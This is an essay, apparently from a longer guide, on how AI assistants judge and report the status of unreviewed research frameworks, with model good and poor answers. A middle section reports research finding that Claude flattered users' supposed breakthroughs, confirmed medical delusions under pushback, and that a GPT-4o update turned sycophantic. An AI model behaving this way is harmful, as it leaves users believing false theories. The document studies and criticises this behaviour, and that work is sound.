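The Alignment Journal's founders planned how to use AI before the journal opened for submissions. Their first priority is to have AI suggest human reviewers. Alignment draws on fields that rarely cite one another, and a language model may detect that two groups are working on the same problem under different names. A bad suggestion does little harm because the editor can ignore it.

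They also want AI to look for serious problems before a paper goes to reviewers, but only problems that an editor can confirm by reading a quoted paragraph or two. At first, only the editor would see the list. If the system proves accurate, the journal might automatically return flagged papers to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. Reviewers would receive a separate AI report, costing about $30, only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence theirs. The journal has yet to show how well these plans work.

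Hullman would draw a similar line. She thinks current AI is well suited to integrity checks, such as finding fake references or missing materials, but objects to using signals like preregistration or robustness to rank work by its scientific value. Researchers still dispute what those signals show, and good science can lack them. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, was simpler than the old one but at first less accurate. She proposes that people who build AI reviewers state what each signal is supposed to be evidence of, and under what assumptions.

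The same division helps an assistant decide when to involve a specialist. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Checking a proof is a crisp task, while deciding what a good score on a deception benchmark implies about a more capable system is a fuzzy one. Alignment research involves many such fuzzy decisions because nobody can directly observe how a future system will behave.

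An assistant can settle most crisp questions itself. It should recommend a specialist when the user's decision depends on a fuzzy judgement and a mistake would have serious consequences, particularly if different models disagree or the assistant has missed errors of the relevant kind that were inserted as a test. It should also recommend one when the answer may depend on knowledge that experts share but haven't written down, which Collins and colleagues consider essential to judging fringe science, and for questions of novelty and significance, where the AAAI-26 system was weakest.

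One specialist may not be enough for an expensive decision, given how often experts disagree. Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate 52 conceptual arguments independently, then discuss their ratings for seven or eight hours. The raters resolved nearly all of their large disagreements, many of which came from reading the same text differently. A user who can afford two specialists should therefore ask for their opinions separately, then have them talk to each other.

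## Reporting the verdict to a reader or to the author

An assistant can reach the right verdict and still mislead the user when reporting it. "Promising, but not peer-reviewed" fits thousands of documents and doesn't help the user decide what to do. The assistant should name the claim it assessed, give that claim's status and the main reason for the verdict, and say what it didn't check. It should also describe the easiest test that could change the verdict. This fits in a short paragraph, but the emphasis should depend on whether the user wants to rely on the framework, cite it in a literature review, or hear whether their own work is a breakthrough.

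### Words for a claim's status

Review covers a whole document and a test covers one claim in it, so "unreviewed" and "untested" mean different things, though people often treat them as the same. Strangers reproduced Muon's results while it was unreviewed, and a paper at a leading conference may contain claims that nobody has tested.

| Status | When it applies | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | No independent reviewer has accepted the document | Which claims the assistant checked itself |
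| Untested | Nobody, including the author, has reported a test | Whether anyone could test the claim as it stands |
| Reported only by the author | The author gives a result that nobody else has confirmed | Whether the code and data are available |
| Tested and failed | A test that could have found the effect didn't find it | Who ran it, on which model, and how small an effect it could have missed |
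| Reproduced | Someone other than the author got the same result | Whether they used the author's code, model and questions |

Each claim in a framework may need its own label, such as "reproduced" for a prompt's effect and "untested" for the theory behind it. Searches miss a lot, so "I found no test" is more accurate than "no test exists".

### Whether to rely on a framework

Suppose that the invented framework about coherence is on Zenodo, and that its author includes three sample conversations in which a model kept a correct answer after a user objected. Someone who runs a customer-service chatbot asks whether to use the prompt. A poor answer would be:

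> This published framework takes a new, comprehensive approach to AI coherence. The results are encouraging, but it hasn't been peer reviewed, so it is best used with caution and alongside other sources.

"Published" suggests that someone vetted the document, and "results" makes three anecdotes sound like an experiment. "Caution" could mean anything from reading the prompt first to leaving it alone. A better answer would be:

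> I wouldn't put it in your product yet. You need to know whether the prompt stops a model from dropping a correct answer when a customer objects. The document is unreviewed, but the bigger problem is that it includes only three conversations and no comparison without the prompt. I found no other test. I read the whole document and checked its references, but I haven't run the prompt. You could test it for a few dollars by asking your chatbot 500 questions with this prompt and the same 500 with ordinary instructions of equal length, then objecting to every correct answer. If the chatbot gives in much less often with this prompt, and still accepts corrections when it is wrong, the prompt is worth a small trial.

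The user gets a decision in the first sentence and can stop reading there. An assistant that can run the test should offer to run it.

### Whether to cite it

If a literature review uses a term or idea from a framework, it should credit the framework's author, whether or not the rest of the framework is sound. A citation also makes sense when other researchers have tested the framework or built on it, when it contains a result that readers can check, or when the review is a survey of what people are proposing. The assistant should not cite a framework only to support a claim that the framework gives no evidence for, because the citation would make the claim look better supported than it is.

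The framework's status belongs in the same sentence as the claim, or the one after it. Otherwise the next writer may copy the claim without the warning, and an untested idea can end up in the reviewed literature, as bixonimania did through the article in Cureus. A poor sentence for the review would be:

> Recent work shows that coherence prompting reduces sycophancy.

A good version would be:

> The term "intent coherence" comes from a framework that an independent researcher posted on Zenodo. The author proposes that a system prompt can raise intent coherence, but reports no controlled test.

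The assistant can put the rest of its report in a note to the user:

> I'd cite this unreviewed framework only for the term, because three sample conversations aren't evidence that the prompt works. I haven't run the prompt or checked whether engineers use another name for the same idea. If the prompt worked better than an ordinary one of equal length, the framework would also belong in your methods section.

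The assistant should list the documents it left out and explain why, since omitting a document isn't a verdict on it. It should apply the same rule to every source. An assistant that excludes the Zenodo framework because it is untested, but includes an equally untested proposal from a well-known company's blog, is selecting by prestige.

### Assistants that confirm breakthroughs

Authors who ask about their own work face a different risk, because the assistant may tell them what they hope to hear. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Among other things, they measured "reality distortion potential", whether a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant ones, another rated the rest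 from none to severe, and software grouped similar cases.

One cluster consists of supposed breakthroughs in physics, mathematics, cryptography and computing. In conversations of about 15 to 60 exchanges, Claude praised users' theories with terms like "GENIUS" and "PhD-LEVEL", and rarely asked for a proof or an experiment. Users who were unsure at first became confident that they had solved famous problems such as quantum gravity or the Riemann hypothesis.

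Sharma and colleagues rated this cluster moderate, the level for validating questionable beliefs or failing to challenge misperceptions. They rated a similar cluster about medical theories severe, the level for confirming delusions or inventing information. In those conversations, Claude often began cautiously but gave way when the user pushed back.

Severe cases of every kind made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That figure covers topics from government surveillance to romance and leaves out clusters rated moderate, so it isn't the rate at which Claude confirmed false breakthroughs. It also doesn't measure how Claude usually responded to people who claimed a breakthrough, because most of the 1.5 million conversations were about something else. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but moderate and severe are only one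 level apart.

Flattery caused distortion more often than invented facts did. In most clusters, the distortion grew during the conversation as the user looked for confirmation, got it, and built on it.

Users seldom object to this. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, often because they regretted it. People can notice when they regret sending a message, but someone who has come to believe a false theory thinks the conversation went well. The ratings can't show whether the same users would have preferred a franker answer.

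This is a problem for developers who train models on user feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how a 2025 update made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous" after the company focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later explained that its tests had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the update seemed to like it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores an assistant's answers during training to shape how it responds. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. This hardly changed the share of disempowering answers, even though the preference model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

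Newer models may do better. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the company's published rules, including one against sycophancy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports broad improvement over time, though a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. But the tests cover all the rules with a small number of examples, so they provide little evidence of how a model treats an author after forty enthusiastic exchanges.

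### A self-check for authors

A guide posted on LessWrong in 2025, for people who believe they have made a breakthrough with an AI's help, recommends a quick first check:

1. Open a leading model that has never discussed the idea, preferably on a new account, with memory and personalisation turned off.
2. Decide how much weight to give its answer before seeing it.
3. Attach a document with the main claims and evidence, and ask for an assessment without revealing who wrote it.
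4. If the answer is critical, don't take it back to the model that helped develop the idea, because that model may explain the criticism away.

An idea that survives then needs a specific hypothesis, an experiment that could refute it, and preregistered predictions. The author should have these before writing the idea up, as briefly as possible, and asking other people for comments.

One reader objected to the second step, arguing that authors should engage with a model's criticisms instead of committing to an answer in advance, because the model may have misunderstood a complicated idea. The guide's author replied that people who have been fooled have usually had plenty of feedback on details, but not on whether the whole project makes sense, and can easily dismiss an answer they don't like. Authors can do both if they commit to an action rather than a belief. For example, an author might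 promise to run a controlled test before writing more if the new model's answer is that the main claim has no evidence.

Readers also found that the check's result depends on the model and the prompt's wording. One reader tried it on an essay about ageing that they considered slightly cranky. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the essay masterful and largely valid, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity but only 2 for novelty. GPT-5 Pro ranked another text, which AI models had written and rewritten, above several well-known essays, but ChatGPT classed it as the work of a crank when prompted to filter out spam from cranks. Those models are now more than a year old, but an author should still ask a neutral question and try two models.

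One reader was deep in an AI-assisted project when the guide appeared, and recognised the project in its list of warning signs. The reader felt "crushed and humiliated", but half-decided that the guide didn't apply because the AI had only helped to organise the reasoning, and kept working in constant dread. Experts never replied to the reader's messages. The reader finally decided to prepare the work for peer review, since reviewers would at least have to consider it, and later warned that people with sensible ideas may be put off pursuing them.

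This one person's account doesn't establish whether the project was any good. But the warning hurt the reader without settling anything, because it was about people in that situation rather than the reader's own claims. An assistant can read the work and say which part needs what evidence, which the guide and the silent experts couldn't do.

### What to tell an author

Suppose that the author of the coherence framework asks whether it is a breakthrough. A poor answer would be:

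> This is groundbreaking work. Your coherence law unifies ideas that leading laboratories have missed, and it could change how we think about alignment. The next step is to share it with the world.

Calling it pseudoscience would be nearly as bad, since the assistant hasn't tested the prompt and the author would learn nothing about how to improve it. A good answer would be:

> No, the evidence here doesn't support that. I think the claim most worth pursuing is that your prompt makes a model less likely to drop a correct answer when someone objects. It's specific enough to test, but I found no test of it, and nobody has reviewed the document. Your three conversations can't show that the prompt made the difference, because you didn't try the same questions without it. The equation doesn't help yet, since you don't say how to measure drift. I haven't run the prompt, and I've searched only briefly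 for earlier work. The easiest next step is to compare it with an ordinary prompt of the same length on 500 questions. If yours clearly did better, that would be a small, useful result, though not a solution to alignment. I can help you set up the test, and I suggest deciding now what result would make you drop the claim.

The answer begins with "no" because an author who reads praise first may stop there. Models also tend to make open questions sound half solved, so if the assistant has searched properly and found no tests of the idea, it should say so just as plainly.

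*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. Suppose 1,000 authors ask an assistant about their self-published alignment frameworks, and ten of the frameworks contain a sound new result. Calling every framework a breakthrough would mislead at least 990 authors, while calling every one worthless would be unfair to the other ten, whom the assistant couldn't identify. If none of the authors has run a controlled test, the assistant could accurately say so to all 1,000 and explain how to run one.

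Kindness can affect the order and wording of an answer but not the verdict. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have helped, but it can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were. Similarly, an assistant can tell an author that a missing control is a common mistake, which is true and softens the criticism. It should praise only what it can point to, such as a clear definition. It needn't guess at the author's intelligence or motives, or at whether an AI fooled them, because none of this affects whether the prompt works.

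### When the user is distressed or can't let go

Most people who overrate their own theories aren't ill, and suggesting that someone see a doctor just because their framework is weak would be insulting. An assistant should worry mostly about what is happening in the author's life, for example if they have stopped sleeping, are about to leave a job or spend their savings on the framework, or have broken with everyone who doubts it.

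A fixed belief is easier to see in the conversation itself. In the severe clusters that Sharma and colleagues found, users treated each confirmation from Claude as proof, and some built theories that no evidence could count against. Others cited agreement from several chatbots. An assistant should explain that another chatbot's agreement adds little, and change its verdict only for new evidence or a new argument. It can also ask what result would convince the author that the framework doesn't work. If the author can't name one, debating the details further is unlikely to help, and the assistant should stop helping to extend the theory, though it can still offer to help test it.

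The assistant can't diagnose anyone from a conversation, and telling people that they are delusional will probably end the conversation without changing their minds. It can acknowledge how much the work means to them, suggest putting off decisions that are hard to reverse, and encourage them to talk to someone who knows them well. Lost sleep or severe distress is a reason to suggest seeing a doctor, whether or not the framework has merit. If there is a risk to life, the assistant should address that before discussing the framework. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information in such cases, even when the company deploying it has restricted what it may discuss.

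### What developers ask of their models

Askell and colleagues want Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when that means contradicting official scientific bodies. Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and engage critically with speculative ideas "rather than giving empty validation". They regard deliberately vague answers as a form of cowardice, so an assistant that calls every framework "thought-provoking" does not meet their standard.

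Anthropic's guidelines give Claude less help with deciding how much to believe a document. They say to be sceptical of "content from low-quality or unreliable websites", but Zenodo is a well-run site that holds both good and bad work. They mention that Anthropic might issue separate guidance on weighing search results. They also don't explain what counts as a good reason to disagree with experts, and a fluently written framework can easily offer one that sounds good.

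An assistant could also misapply the passage that lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. Claude may do this because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice. The context is less clear when someone asks what "ethical resonance" does, so the assistant should attribute the explanation to the framework's author. It is harder to decide whether the assistant should also volunteer that nobody has tested the idea, since Askell and colleagues want Claude to offer useful information unasked but also to avoid unnecessary caveats. A reasonable rule is to mention that the idea is untested whenever that could change what the user does next.

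OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which relies more on explicit rules. As OpenAI explained in March 2026, truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so an author's excitement shouldn't change the verdict. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version put the rule against sycophancy at this level but made expressing uncertainty a guideline, which context alone can override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user asks why a framework works before anyone has shown that it does.

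The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.

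Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage against both seeking "immediate approval" and privately deciding what a user really wants. The model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them. For an author about to publish an untested framework, that suggests a clear warning followed by help. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. Assessing an outsider's claim is one such case, because the five values don't determine how much evidence a model needs before it treats the claim as credible.

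Requests for writing help are harder still, because an author may know that the prompt is untested and still ask for a persuasive paper about it. Askell and colleagues don't count a persuasive essay as lying, because Claude and the user both know that it doesn't express Claude's own view. OpenAI's March explanation likewise lets a user explicitly ask for a different factual stance, because the request keeps the change transparent. But people who later find the paper on Zenodo won't have seen the request. Askell and colleagues also don't want Claude to produce deceptive documents, though they leave open when a one-sided paper becomes deceptive. An assistant can reasonably argue the author's case as strongly as the evidence allows, provided that the paper states that the prompt is untested.
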